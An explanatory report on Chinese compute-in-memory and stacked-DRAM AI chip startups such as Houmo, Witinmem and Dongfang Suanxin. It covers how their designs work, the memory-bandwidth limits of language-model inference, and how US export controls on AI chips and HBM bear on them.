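# China's compute-in-memory AI chip startups under US export controls

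## What compute-in-memory is and what the export controls restrict

Compute-in-memory (CIM) means doing multiplications inside the memory array that holds the data, instead of sending the data to a separate arithmetic unit. Among Chinese AI chip startups, Houmo AI and Witinmem use this approach, while Dongfang Suanxin and Nano-core Chip use a related one, placing the processor directly beneath stacked memory. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, is a shareholder in Houmo. Houmo's chief executive, Wu Qiang, says in KrASIA's *Beyond the cloud, Houmo.AI sees AI compute shifting to the edge* (2025) that China's planning commission and industry ministry have held closed-door meetings on the technology.

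Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI processors to China, and since December 2024 it has also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory those processors use. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the startups and their backers argue that a different design can deliver useful AI performance without HBM or the newest process nodes. A process node is a manufacturing generation, such as 14 nm or 7 nm; smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient transistors.

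### Why memory limits AI chips

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and running the model means multiplying these tables by lists of numbers that represent the text. In one such matrix-vector multiplication, with a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the processor multiplies each weight in the first row by the matching entry in the list and adds up the products to get one number of the result. It then does the same for the other 4,095 rows. The table holds about 16.8 million weights, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition. If each weight occupies one byte, the chip reads 16.8 megabytes to perform 33.6 million operations, or two operations per byte.

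AI processors can do far more arithmetic than that. Google's Ironwood chip performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 7.37 terabytes a second from its memory, according to the specifications collected by Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. It therefore needs about 626 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Engineers express this as a ceiling, the roofline:

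attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations per byte. When I is 2, Ironwood runs at about 0.3 per cent of its peak, and doubling its arithmetic units would not make it any faster.

Inference, the running of a finished model, has two stages. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, and decode is limited by reading weights from memory. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) supplies 1,000 lists for each table, so every weight the chip reads serves all of them, and the count rises to about 2,000 operations per byte of weights. Decode writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has only one list to work with. It uses each weight once, then has to read the weights again for the next token. *HyPAIC* (2026),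 a design study for a personal AI computer, describes the two stages in the usual terms, with prefill multiplying matrices by matrices and decode multiplying matrices by vectors.

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Ironwood could read that about 53 times a second, so a single user could get at most 53 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The chip also has to reread the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. By Patel and Singh's figures, this model's cache grows from 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens to 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000.

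Serving many users in one batch eases the memory bandwidth limit, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that decode shifts towards being limited by arithmetic when the batch is large. But each user has a separate key-value cache, and Patel and Singh note that work on these caches stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size. Batching also doesn't help a laptop or robot with only one user.

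The gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth has widened over time. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Fetching data also takes far more energy than computing with it. Fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the processor. Patel and Singh take these figures from older work, and they apply to a 45 nm process, but Moyer gives a similar ratio of a thousand to one in *Merging Memory and Compute*. He adds that conventional designs can use up to 90 per cent of their energy on AI workloads just fetching and delivering data.

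A chip's arithmetic speed improves with the process node, while its memory bandwidth depends mainly on the kind of memory and how the chip connects to it. A Chinese startup's chip made on an older node could therefore be competitive in decode at small batch sizes if it had very high bandwidth. High bandwidth would help it much less in prefill, or in training, which resembles prefill.

### SRAM, DRAM, flash and HBM

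SRAM sits on the processor die and is the fastest kind of memory, but it takes a lot of area per bit. DRAM is much denser and serves as main memory. Manufacturers make it using a different process, usually as separate chips. Flash is denser still and keeps its contents without power, but reading it is slow and repeated writing wears it out. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies linked by vertical connections through the silicon. It is mounted beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of wires.

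The table below shows how much they differ. The SRAM row uses Patel and Singh's figures for one chip made by the American company Groq. The other rows use Ma and Patterson's approximate values.

| Memory | Unit | Capacity | Read bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | One Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 80,000 GB/s |
| DRAM | One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s |
| HBM | One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s |
| Flash | One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s |

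SRAM holds too little data to fit a large model on a few chips. Groq spreads a 70-billion-parameter model over hundreds of chips, and Ma and Patterson report that both Groq and Cerebras, another American company that relied on SRAM, later had to add external DRAM. Nearly every large AI processor uses HBM as a compromise, but few companies make it. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97 per cent of HBM wafer production. HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip.

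### Three designs under one name

The Chinese term *cunsuan yiti*, roughly "storage and computing in one", can cover more than CIM. In December 2022 China Mobile's research institute published a white paper on it with Huawei, ZTE, two universities and several chip companies, including Witinmem (知存科技), which summarised the text in *产学研联合编写,首个《存算一体白皮书》权威发布*. The term's broad sense covers near-memory computing, processing in memory and computing in memory, in order of decreasing distance between storage and arithmetic, while its narrow sense covers only the last. English usage is also inconsistent. Ma and Patterson complain that recent papers blur the categories, and they use "processing in memory" for logic on the same die as the memory and "near-memory computing" for logic on a separate die nearby.

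CIM proper means computing inside the memory array. In a flash array, each cell can store a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. Their total is one entry of the matrix-vector product, and a converter turns it into a digital number. In an SRAM array, designers can instead put small digital multipliers and adders among the cells, which avoids the imprecision of analogue currents.

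Wu Qiang told 36Kr that CIM was "less reliant" on advanced nodes because the chip gains efficiency by moving less data. That is plausible for the energy used in arithmetic, but it doesn't mean that computing in SRAM can replace HBM. The SRAM arrays hold only a small part of a large language model at any moment, and the rest has to be loaded from outside them. By the company's figures, Houmo's M50 chip reads its external memory at 153.6 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. A flash array can store weights permanently, so it needs neither HBM nor an advanced node, but only for models that fit inside it. According to the white paper, the CIM products then on sale were used for voice and video functions on small devices, a market that never used HBM. At its present scale, flash can't substitute for HBM or advanced nodes in a data-centre accelerator.

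Near-memory computing keeps the memory cells unchanged and places ordinary processing circuits close to them, for instance in a memory controller or on the die at the base of a memory stack. Ma and Patterson prefer it to processing in memory for data centres because the logic can use a process meant for logic, the memory keeps its full density, and software can divide a model into pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes instead of 32 to 64 megabytes. How much it reduces the need for restricted inputs depends on the memory. Logic in the base die of an HBM stack still needs HBM, whereas logic beside ordinary DRAM does not. In either case, moving the logic closer to memory does not by itself change the process node it needs.

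The third design, DRAM stacked on logic by hybrid bonding, is a form of near-memory computing with a much wider connection between memory and logic. A factory makes the two on separate wafers, polishes both and presses them together so that their copper contacts join without solder. The contacts can cover the whole face of the chip, whereas a conventional processor has to run its memory wires out through its edges. The additional wires increase bandwidth, and because they are short, moving each bit takes less energy.

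Dongfang Suanxin (also known in English as Orient Computing) announced a chip of this kind, the DF1000, in July 2026. *China's Orient Computing unveils 14nm AI chip designed to bypass HBM constraints* (Li, 2026) describes it as a 14 nm design meant to reduce reliance on both advanced nodes and HBM, which are restricted. At the launch, the company put the chip's memory bandwidth at 6.4 terabytes a second, according to *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 快科技. The company itself calls the technology near-memory computing. Its chairman, Wei Shaojun, told China Daily that the launch was a step towards ending the dependence of high-end chips on advanced manufacturing (*New AI chip to boost computing hardware*, 2026).

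That claim is stronger for the memory than for the process node. Stacked DRAM does the same job as HBM, so it can substitute directly if the claimed bandwidth is real. An older process slows decode only a little, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle, but it slows prefill and training much more. Heat also makes stacked designs better suited to decode, since a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson propose running the logic at low clock speed and voltage, which they consider acceptable because decode needs so little arithmetic.

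### The four groups of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It usually requires exporters to get a licence rather than banning a sale outright. For the most sensitive goods and buyers, it announces in advance that it will refuse applications by default.

BIS restricted sales of AI chips in October 2022 and revised the limits in October 2023. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Nvidia's A100 and H100 among the products covered. The limits depend on a chip's computing power and its computing power per unit of area, whatever its internal design. By February 2026 the Trump administration had decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. But in November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule against remote access, which took effect on 19 November.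 It requires a licence for controlled chips when the seller knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

**Sales of HBM.** Chinese firms could buy HBM in volume until BIS published rules on 2 December 2024 that barred sales of HBM2E, the 2019 generation, and all later generations. HBM2 remains available to buyers who do not put it into AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix have to comply because they manufacture with American equipment, and the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. Chinese buyers had anticipated the restriction. Grunewald and Akula estimate that they bought about 13 million stacks from Samsung beforehand, enough for some 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Grunewald and Akula also expect Chinese factories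 to produce enough HBM in 2026 for perhaps 600,000 H100-class processors, but call that estimate highly uncertain.

The October 2022 package also barred US firms from knowingly supplying Chinese factories that make "advanced-node integrated circuits", the rules' term for the chips they are meant to keep from being made in China. In December 2024 BIS added more manufacturing tools to the controls, including machines for making the vertical connections inside HBM, and claimed jurisdiction over foreign equipment that contains even one chip made with US technology. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have comparable controls of their own.

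Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, face separate rules. In 2020, the United States stopped the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making Huawei's designs. Under a later due diligence rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved status is a controlled data-centre chip. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

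**Listed companies.** US suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to any company on the Entity List. In December 2024 BIS added 140 names, including most of China's makers of chip equipment and Empyrean, a leading developer of chip-design software. Sixteen of them, close to Huawei and the foundry SMIC, face wider restrictions that also bind foreign suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, stayed off the list. A September 2025 rule would have extended the list to subsidiaries of listed firms, but BIS suspended it that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

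### How the controls reach a chip made in China

The limits on AI chips apply to sales to China. When a Chinese company designs a chip, has it made in a Chinese factory and sells it to a Chinese customer, BIS has no export to license, whatever the chip's speed. On paper, the foreign direct product rules can reach further, because Chinese factories use American equipment. But CSIS observes of the 2024 equipment rule that Washington does not expect Chinese firms inside China to comply, and relies on the rule's effect on American and allied companies, which have much to lose.

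The controls therefore affect Chinese chips through what their makers have to buy. A Chinese foundry needs foreign machines, spare parts and servicing. A designer that uses a foreign foundry instead faces the presumption about data-centre chips. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for American design software. None of these companies can freely import modern HBM.

CIM in SRAM or flash uses no HBM, so it avoids the HBM restriction but remains exposed to restrictions on foundries. Stacked DRAM changes the exposure more, because it replaces HBM, a finished component that China cannot legally import, with ordinary DRAM and a bonding step, both of which Chinese companies may be able to supply themselves. Both still involve some foreign dependence. CXMT's DRAM production relies on machines from the US companies Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron. But CXMT can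 still buy many of these machines, and Grunewald and Akula list hybrid bonding equipment among the gaps in the December 2024 rules.

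## Houmo and Witinmem: computing inside SRAM and flash

Houmo and Witinmem both make chips that compute inside the memory array. Houmo builds digital arrays from SRAM for laptops, robots and small servers. Witinmem builds analogue arrays from flash, so far mainly for earphones and other small battery-powered devices.

### How a digital SRAM array multiplies

A digital SRAM array keeps the weights in its cells and has small multipliers and adders beside them. It reads each input one bit at a time, starting with the most significant bit. In each clock cycle, a multiplier multiplies a weight by the current bit of its input. That bit is 0 or 1, so the product is either zero or the weight itself, which takes only a few logic gates to compute. A tree of adders then sums the products along the row, and an accumulator doubles its running total and adds the new sum, so earlier bits count for more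 than later ones.

Suppose a row holds the weights 5 and 3, and the inputs are 6 and 3, which are 0110 and 0011 in binary. The answer should be 5 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 39, and the array reaches it in four cycles:

| Cycle | Input bits | Sum from the adders | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 5 | 2 × 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 × 5 + 8 = 18 |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | 3 | 2 × 18 + 3 = 39 |

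*Classification of Computing in Memory Principles* (hacker-d3j39sy, 2024), a contributor article on the technology site HackerNoon, describes a larger version from the 2022 International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), the main meeting for chip designers. It has 64 such rows of 64 four-bit weights, all working at once, so the array finishes 4,096 multiplications in four cycles. Each result has 14 bits, enough for the largest possible sum, so the array loses no precision.

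The extra circuits take up space. A one-bit adder typically needs 28 transistors, and each memory cell in this design has 12, twice as many as an ordinary SRAM cell. One 28 nm array cited by hacker-d3j39sy stores 1.041 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, a model with one billion 8-bit weights would need more than 7,000 square millimetres of silicon, over eight times the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A chip that runs a larger model therefore keeps the weights in external DRAM. It copies some of them into the arrays, computes with them and copies in the next batch. SRAM suits this because it is quick to rewrite and doesn't wear out.

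Packing arithmetic so tightly also causes engineering problems. Houmo's Wu Qiang told KrASIA that many circuits switching at once can draw a surge of current, which makes the supply voltage drop. Standard design software was not enough to test the arrays for manufacturing faults, so Houmo developed its own test systems. Wu said a reliable design took four years of trial and error.

Wu also says that CIM depends less on advanced process nodes, but SRAM arrays do gain from them. TSMC's 22 nm array from 2021, also cited by hacker-d3j39sy, performed 89 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt and 16.3 TOPS per square millimetre. In 2026 TSMC engineers reported up to 234.4 TOPS per watt and 511.9 TOPS per square millimetre from a 2 nm test chip, according to the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip conference. Number formats and test conditions may differ, but the figures suggest that energy efficiency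 rose about 2.6 times and throughput per unit area about 31 times. CIM may make an older node more useful, but competitors with access to the newest node can also use CIM.

### How a flash array multiplies

A flash cell is a transistor that stores electrical charge, and the amount of charge sets the conductance that represents the weight. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight through Ohm's law, and the resulting currents add up on the shared wire through Kirchhoff's current law.

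Take a table with 3 and 1 in the first row and 2 and 4 in the second, and an input list of 2 and 1. Let one unit of weight be one microsiemens of conductance and one unit of input be 0.1 volts. The chip applies 0.2 volts to the first input line and 0.1 volts to the second, and each output wire collects the current from two cells:

first wire: 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 microamps

second wire: 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 microamps

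A converter counts each 0.1 microamps as one unit and outputs the digital values 7 and 8. These are the correct entries, since 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a negative weight with a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other.

Both sums appear at the same time, as would all the sums in a much larger array. Ordinary memory reads one row at a time, whereas a flash array activates many rows and columns together. Wang Shaodi, Witinmem's founder and chief executive, said in a talk that one memory cycle can complete a million multiplications and additions, according to advancedchip's *Storage And Computing Integrated Chip, Possibly Going From End To Cloud*.

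Analogue currents are less exact than digital bits. If the first cell's conductance drifts from 3 to 3.3 microsiemens, the first wire carries 0.76 microamps and the converter rounds the result to 8 instead of 7. Temperature, electrical noise and small differences between transistors cause similar errors. An exact sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers can also take 26 bits, and a converter with that resolution would be impractical, so the chip drops the less significant part of each sum. Neural networks tolerate some of this error. hacker-d3j39sy concludes that analogue arrays suit small devices that need low power more than high accuracy, and that digital arrays suit larger and more precise workloads.

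### Houmo's move from cars to laptops

Wu had worked at Intel, AMD, Facebook and the Chinese car-chip company Horizon Robotics before he started Houmo in late 2020. Its first chip, the H30, came out in May 2023 and was meant for driver assistance. According to Wilson's *Houmo.AI Claims To Have Created The First Chinese HPC AI Chip*, the H30 used a 12 nm process and peaked at 256 TOPS at 8-bit precision on 35 watts. The Journey 5, a competing 16 nm car chip, offered 128 TOPS for the same power. Some of the H30's lead may come from its newer process.

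Houmo also gave results for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The H30 processed 8,700 images a second when given one at a time and 10,300 a second in batches of eight. ResNet-50 takes roughly 8 billion operations per image, so the chip reached between a quarter and a third of its peak. Image networks like ResNet-50 use each weight many times per image, so they put little strain on memory bandwidth. The test therefore shows that the arrays work, but it is a poor guide to how fast such a chip would run a language model.

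The H30 failed commercially because it was too powerful and too expensive. Carmakers were cutting prices in 2023, and Wu told KrASIA that some suppliers advertised complete driver-assistance systems for as little as 1,000 yuan, about $140. Larger competitors had won much of the market, and few customers wanted to adapt their software to a newcomer's chip. Houmo was well into developing a successor, the H50, planned for mass production in 2025, when Wu abandoned the car business in late 2023.

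Houmo then scaled down the H30 and tuned it for language models. In early 2024 it showed the resulting M30 at China Mobile's stand at a trade fair in Barcelona, running a six-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. AsianFin's *China's Houmo AI Debuts Edge AI Chip for Large Models at WAIC* (2025) gives the size as 60 billion, probably by mistake, since Wu himself gave the smaller number.

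The M50, which Houmo launched in July 2025, is the first chip it designed for language models from the start. The company lists these specifications:

- 160 TOPS at 8-bit integer precision (INT8)
- 100 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit floating-point format it calls bFP16
- up to 48 gigabytes of memory, read at 153.6 gigabytes a second
- about 10 watts of power

Houmo also sells the M50 on cards for PCs and small servers, and the largest of these has four chips and 640 TOPS.

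The company says the M50 can run models of up to 70 billion parameters. This is plausible if a model that size is compressed to 4 bits per weight, since it then takes 35 gigabytes and leaves some room in the chip's memory for the key-value cache. At 8 bits it would take 70 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### What the efficiency claims leave out

Houmo claims that its core computing unit takes up about 30 per cent of the area of a conventional one and uses about 10 per cent of the power. Nano-core says its SRAM arrays have four to six times the computing density and five to ten times the energy efficiency of a conventional design. 吕 points out in *微纳核芯半年融资30亿元，三颗AI芯片计划2027年初送测* that Nano-core has not published its test conditions or full specifications for the comparison chip. Houmo's percentages also depend on which conventional unit it chose as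 a baseline.

The comparison covers only the core, leaving out the memory controllers, the general-purpose processors, the wiring that carries data between arrays, and the external DRAM. By Houmo's own figures, the H30's core achieved 15 TOPS per watt, more than seven times the efficiency of a conventional chip, but the whole H30 reached only 7.3. At 15 TOPS per watt, the core would use about 17 of the chip's 35 watts, and everything else would use 18. If a conventional core needed seven times as much power and the rest of the chip stayed the same, the total would be about 137 watts. On this rough estimate, a sevenfold improvement in the core makes the whole chip about four times as efficient when it is busy with arithmetic.

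CIM saves much less energy in decode than in prefill, because in decode the chip spends most of its energy fetching weights from external memory. The brokerage Huajin Securities (华金证券, 2025) puts the energy of moving data at about 10,000 picojoules from external DRAM and 50 from on-chip SRAM, compared with 5 for computing with it. Suppose CIM cuts the combined energy of SRAM access and computing from 55 picojoules to 5.5, in line with Houmo's claim about power. In decode for one user, the chip uses each fetched weight once, so the total falls from 10,055 picojoules to about 10,006, a saving of half a per cent. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, each fetch serves 1,000 uses and takes 10 picojoules per use, so the total falls from 65 picojoules to 15.5, less than a quarter of the original energy.

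These figures are coarse, and the calculation ignores how real chips reuse data. Still, it shows that an SRAM array saves a lot of energy on work with many operations per byte, such as prefill and image recognition, but very little on decode for a single user when the weights sit in external memory. *ROM SRAM混合存内计算架构综述*, a 2025 review from Tsinghua University by 杜, 尹 and colleagues, makes the related point that a CIM chip needs a lot of storage on the die to avoid accessing external memory. The review covers arrays that combine SRAM with read-only memory, which is denser but fixes the weights at the factory.

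The M50 has the same imbalance. It offers 160 TOPS and 153.6 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, or about 1,040 operations per byte, compared with 626 for Google's Ironwood. Decode for a single user needs about two operations per byte at 8-bit precision, so the M50 would use only 0.2 per cent of its peak compute. Its decoding speed therefore depends on ordinary external memory and hardly at all on the CIM arrays.

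The M50 is rated at 160 TOPS on 10 watts, or 16 TOPS per watt, about twice the H30's figure. Both figures are based on announced peak specifications, and speed and power draw may differ when a chip runs a real model. It is also unclear whether the 10 watts include the external memory chips.

Houmo acknowledges the bandwidth problem in its product plans. According to 窦 (2026), in *后摩智能披露存算一体芯片最新进展 M50已获得150多个产品定点*, co-founder Xin Xiaoxu describes two product lines based on SRAM arrays: flat chips, such as the M50, for uses that need a large memory, and stacked "3D CIM" chips for uses that need high bandwidth.

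### Houmo's business in autumn 2026

By the end of August 2026, Houmo had more than 100 customers and had won places for the M50 in more than 150 products. The company gave these figures at its partner conference in October, when the chip had been in mass production for less than a year. Such a win, called *dingdian* in Chinese, means that a customer has selected a component for a product. The customer may later order a million chips or cancel the product, so the 150 wins show wide interest but not how many chips Houmo has sold.

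Some of the products come from well-known companies. Lenovo showed the P7, a desktop AI computer that it says can run models of up to 122 billion parameters locally. Great Wall, a state-owned computer maker, has a laptop that runs a 35-billion-parameter model. Ugreen and Houmo developed a home storage device that controls smart appliances. A 122-billion-parameter model takes 61 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is more than a single M50 can hold. The P7 must therefore use several chips, keep part of the model in the PC's memory or compress the weights to about 3 bits.

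All of these are personal or household devices, in line with Wu's view of the market. He expects 90 per cent of generative AI inference to run eventually on local devices and 10 per cent in the cloud. If he is right, Houmo could become a large company without replacing any data-centre accelerators. The M50 mainly competes with the AI circuits that Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and others build into their PC processors. Wu thinks those circuits will be enough for light work but that heavier work will need a separate chip.

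Houmo's first stacked chip, the A20, has gone into production. The company says up to 16 of them can work together and that the design makes 50 per cent better use of its arithmetic units than the previous generation. The M6X, a successor to the M50, is still in development. Houmo is aiming for three to six times the M50's "overall capability", a measure it has not defined. It is also planning the A30, a chip for consumer devices. In 2025 Wu promised a DRAM-based chip for 2026 with three times the energy efficiency. The A20 fits that date, but no measurement has yet confirmed the efficiency.

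In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Houmo had closed a financing round of several billion yuan, which would be at least several hundred million dollars. The report, in 东方财富网's *存算一体AI芯片企业后摩智能完成数十亿元B轮融资* (2026), describes the investors as industrial companies, state capital and international funds, but doesn't name them or give a valuation. Houmo plans to spend the money on delivering more M50 chips and on developing the M6X and the next stacked chip. In late 2022, by contrast, US investors stopped backing Chinese chip companies and, as Wu remembers it, "money dried up". Houmo's earlier investors include Sequoia Capital China, Lenovo's investment arm and two regional funds of China Mobile. Its total funding is uncertain because it has raised several rounds in the past year without publishing all the amounts.

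It is also unclear who manufactures Houmo's chips. Wilson gives the H30's process node but no foundry, and Houmo named none when it presented its roadmap in October 2026. The H30's node doesn't identify the foundry, since TSMC, GlobalFoundries and China's SMIC all offer processes in the 12 to 14 nm range. The M50's published specifications omit its node. Houmo's exposure to the controls is therefore hard to judge from public information, because a foreign foundry would have to apply the US presumption about advanced chips, while a Chinese one would depend on imported machines.

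### Witinmem and the market for small devices

Witinmem's suppliers are much better documented, and the main ones are American. The company, which also calls itself Witmem, was founded in 2017 and is based in Beijing. Its arrays use SuperFlash, a flash cell from Silicon Storage Technology (SST), a Californian subsidiary of the US company Microchip. SST sells a version called memBrain, which stores a network's weights and multiplies by them in the same cells. An SST executive called Witinmem "our lead customer" in Microchip's *Computing-in-Memory Innovator Solves Speech Processing Challenges at the Edge* (2022).

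Witinmem followed an early chip, the WTM1001, with the WTM2101, which was in volume production by February 2022 (Clarke, *China startup Witinmem uses analog flash for compute-in-memory*). The WTM2101 filters noise out of speech and recognises a few hundred spoken commands. Because flash keeps its contents without power, the chip can switch its arrays off when idle and restart them at once. It also needs no external memory for the neural network. The next product, the WTM-8, is much larger and processes video. In October 2024, the American foundry GlobalFoundries announced that samples were available and named the two GlobalFoundries processes used for the chip's two dies (GlobalFoundries, 2024).

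| | WTM2101 | WTM-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 40 nm | 28 nm for the flash die, 12 nm for the logic die |
| Weights held in flash | 1.8 million | 64 million |
| Peak speed | 0.05 TOPS | over 24 TOPS |
| Precision | 8 bits | 12 bits |
| Consumption | 5 microamps to 3 milliamps | under 2 watts |
| Intended use | voice and health functions in wearable devices | video in headsets, televisions and phones |

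The figures come from GlobalFoundries and hacker-d3j39sy, and all of them are specifications, not independent measurements.

A speed of 0.05 TOPS is ample for a small network. At that speed, the WTM2101 can go through all its 1.8 million weights almost 14,000 times a second, far more often than speech recognition requires. A language model such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need about 1,100 WTM-8 chips just to hold its weights. The key-value cache would have to be stored elsewhere, because the model adds to it with every token, and flash is slow to write and wears out.

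The claimed gains vary with the source and the comparison. Microchip says its flash arrays consume 10 to 20 times less power than the alternatives. Witinmem claims an efficiency advantage of 10 to 50 times in the GlobalFoundries announcement. *Chinese AI chip startup Witmem's computing-in-memory SoC chip brings AI*, an article by Chen about the chip's use in hearing aids, reports 10 to 200 times the computing power of conventional small processors. An advantage of at least tenfold is plausible for a small network that fits entirely in flash, since the chip doesn't need to use external memory or move weights. The higher figures depend on the processor chosen for comparison.

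The WTM2101 sold about one million units a year early on, in wireless earphones, wearable devices and smart-home products, according to Chen (2023). By October 2026, Witinmem's website listed total shipments of more than ten million chips, 吕 reports, which implies an average of more than two million a year since 2022. Ten million WTM2101s would have a combined peak of about 500,000 TOPS, roughly the same as 108 of Google's Ironwood chips. Witinmem has shown that Chinese companies can sell CIM chips in volume, but the chips' combined computing power is tiny by data-centre standards.

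Around 2021 Wang presented a much more ambitious roadmap for Witinmem, with 128 megabytes of flash and 64 to 100 TOPS by 2024, followed by cloud chips with a gigabyte or more and 500 to 2,000 TOPS. The WTM-8 reached about half the planned capacity, if each weight takes one byte, and well under half the planned speed. Witinmem had expected to launch it in 2023, but it was still at the sampling stage in October 2024. It is uncertain whether the WTM-8 has since entered volume production, and there is little public evidence that the cloud chips exist. 吕 still places Witinmem in the market for low-power devices.

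Witinmem's funding also looks small compared with Houmo's. The company had raised 300 million yuan in total when Clarke wrote about the WTM2101, and it raised another 200 million in January 2023. Its current finances are harder to determine.

Witinmem's chips do without HBM and advanced nodes but still depend on the United States. Their flash cell belongs to one American company, and another makes the WTM-8. To become independent of both, Witinmem would need a different flash cell and a different foundry. Analogue designs depend closely on the electrical behaviour of their cells, so the change would probably mean redesigning and recalibrating the arrays. The licence also gives Witinmem no exclusive advantage, because the US startup Mythic has chosen the same SST technology for its next processors, with a stated efficiency of 120 TOPS per watt, according to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain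 Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026).

### Chinese research on larger arrays

Larger Chinese companies are also researching CIM. Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, presented a joint chip with Tsinghua University at ISSCC in 2026. Other researchers are trying to fit far more weights into flash than Witinmem can.

Witinmem uses NOR flash, in which each cell connects directly to its output wire. NAND flash, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, links cells in long strings and stacks them in many layers. It holds much more data in the same area, but the current has to pass through a whole string of cells, which makes reading slower and the current harder to measure precisely. China already has a large producer of 3D NAND, Yangtze Memory.

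Researchers from the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Yangtze Memory studied how such flash could do the multiplying itself. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A compute-in-memory architecture and system-technology codesign simulator*, estimated from a simulation that it would run the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at about 20 tokens a second.

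Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. At one byte per weight, it is 124 megabytes, so the simulated chip processes about 2.5 gigabytes of weights a second. A single DDR5 module, at 51 gigabytes a second, could deliver the same weights to an ordinary processor about 400 times a second. The case for 3D NAND therefore depends on its capacity and possible energy savings. To run a 70-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens a second, the design would have to process weights more than 500 times as fast, for instance by using many more arrays in parallel.

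## Chips with DRAM stacked on logic: Dongfang Suanxin, Nano-core and others

SRAM and flash arrays are too small to hold a large language model, and the 3D NAND design that might hold one exists only in simulation. Dongfang Suanxin, Nano-core and several smaller companies instead use DRAM bonded directly to the processor, which gives the weights a much wider path to the arithmetic units. Houmo is also moving to stacked DRAM with its A20.

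### How stacking raises bandwidth

Two quantities set a memory's bandwidth:

bandwidth = number of data lines × bits per second on each line

A stack of HBM3 has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of up to about 819 gigabytes a second. HBM4, a later generation, has twice as many lines, which at the same rate gives 1,638 gigabytes a second. The processor's edges have limited space for these lines, so HBM designers have to run each one fast.

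Hybrid bonding uses the whole face of the chip, so it can carry data over many slow lines rather than fewer fast ones. Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 has a stated bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes a second, or 51.2 terabits. If each line carried only 1 gigabit a second, the chip would need 51,200 lines. Copper contacts spaced 10 micrometres apart in both directions fit 10,000 to a square millimetre, so the data lines would take up about 5 square millimetres. Solder bumps 50 micrometres apart would take up 128 square millimetres. A processor using HBM3 would need eight stacks around it to reach the same bandwidth.

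These spacings are illustrative, and a real chip also needs contacts for addresses, commands and power, but five times as many contacts would still cover only about 26 square millimetres. Dongfang Suanxin's own process is supposed to be much finer. The trade outlet 爱集微 (2026) gives a spacing of less than one micrometre in *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车*, a promotional account of the launch. The company also claims ten times as many vertical connections as conventional designs and five times the bandwidth at equal capacity, according to *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026). By the formula above, each connection would then run at half the conventional rate.

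The shorter wires can also save a lot of energy. If moving one bit takes 4 picojoules over a conventional interface and 1 picojoule over a bonded contact, moving 51.2 terabits a second takes 205 watts over the interface and 51 watts over the bonded contacts.

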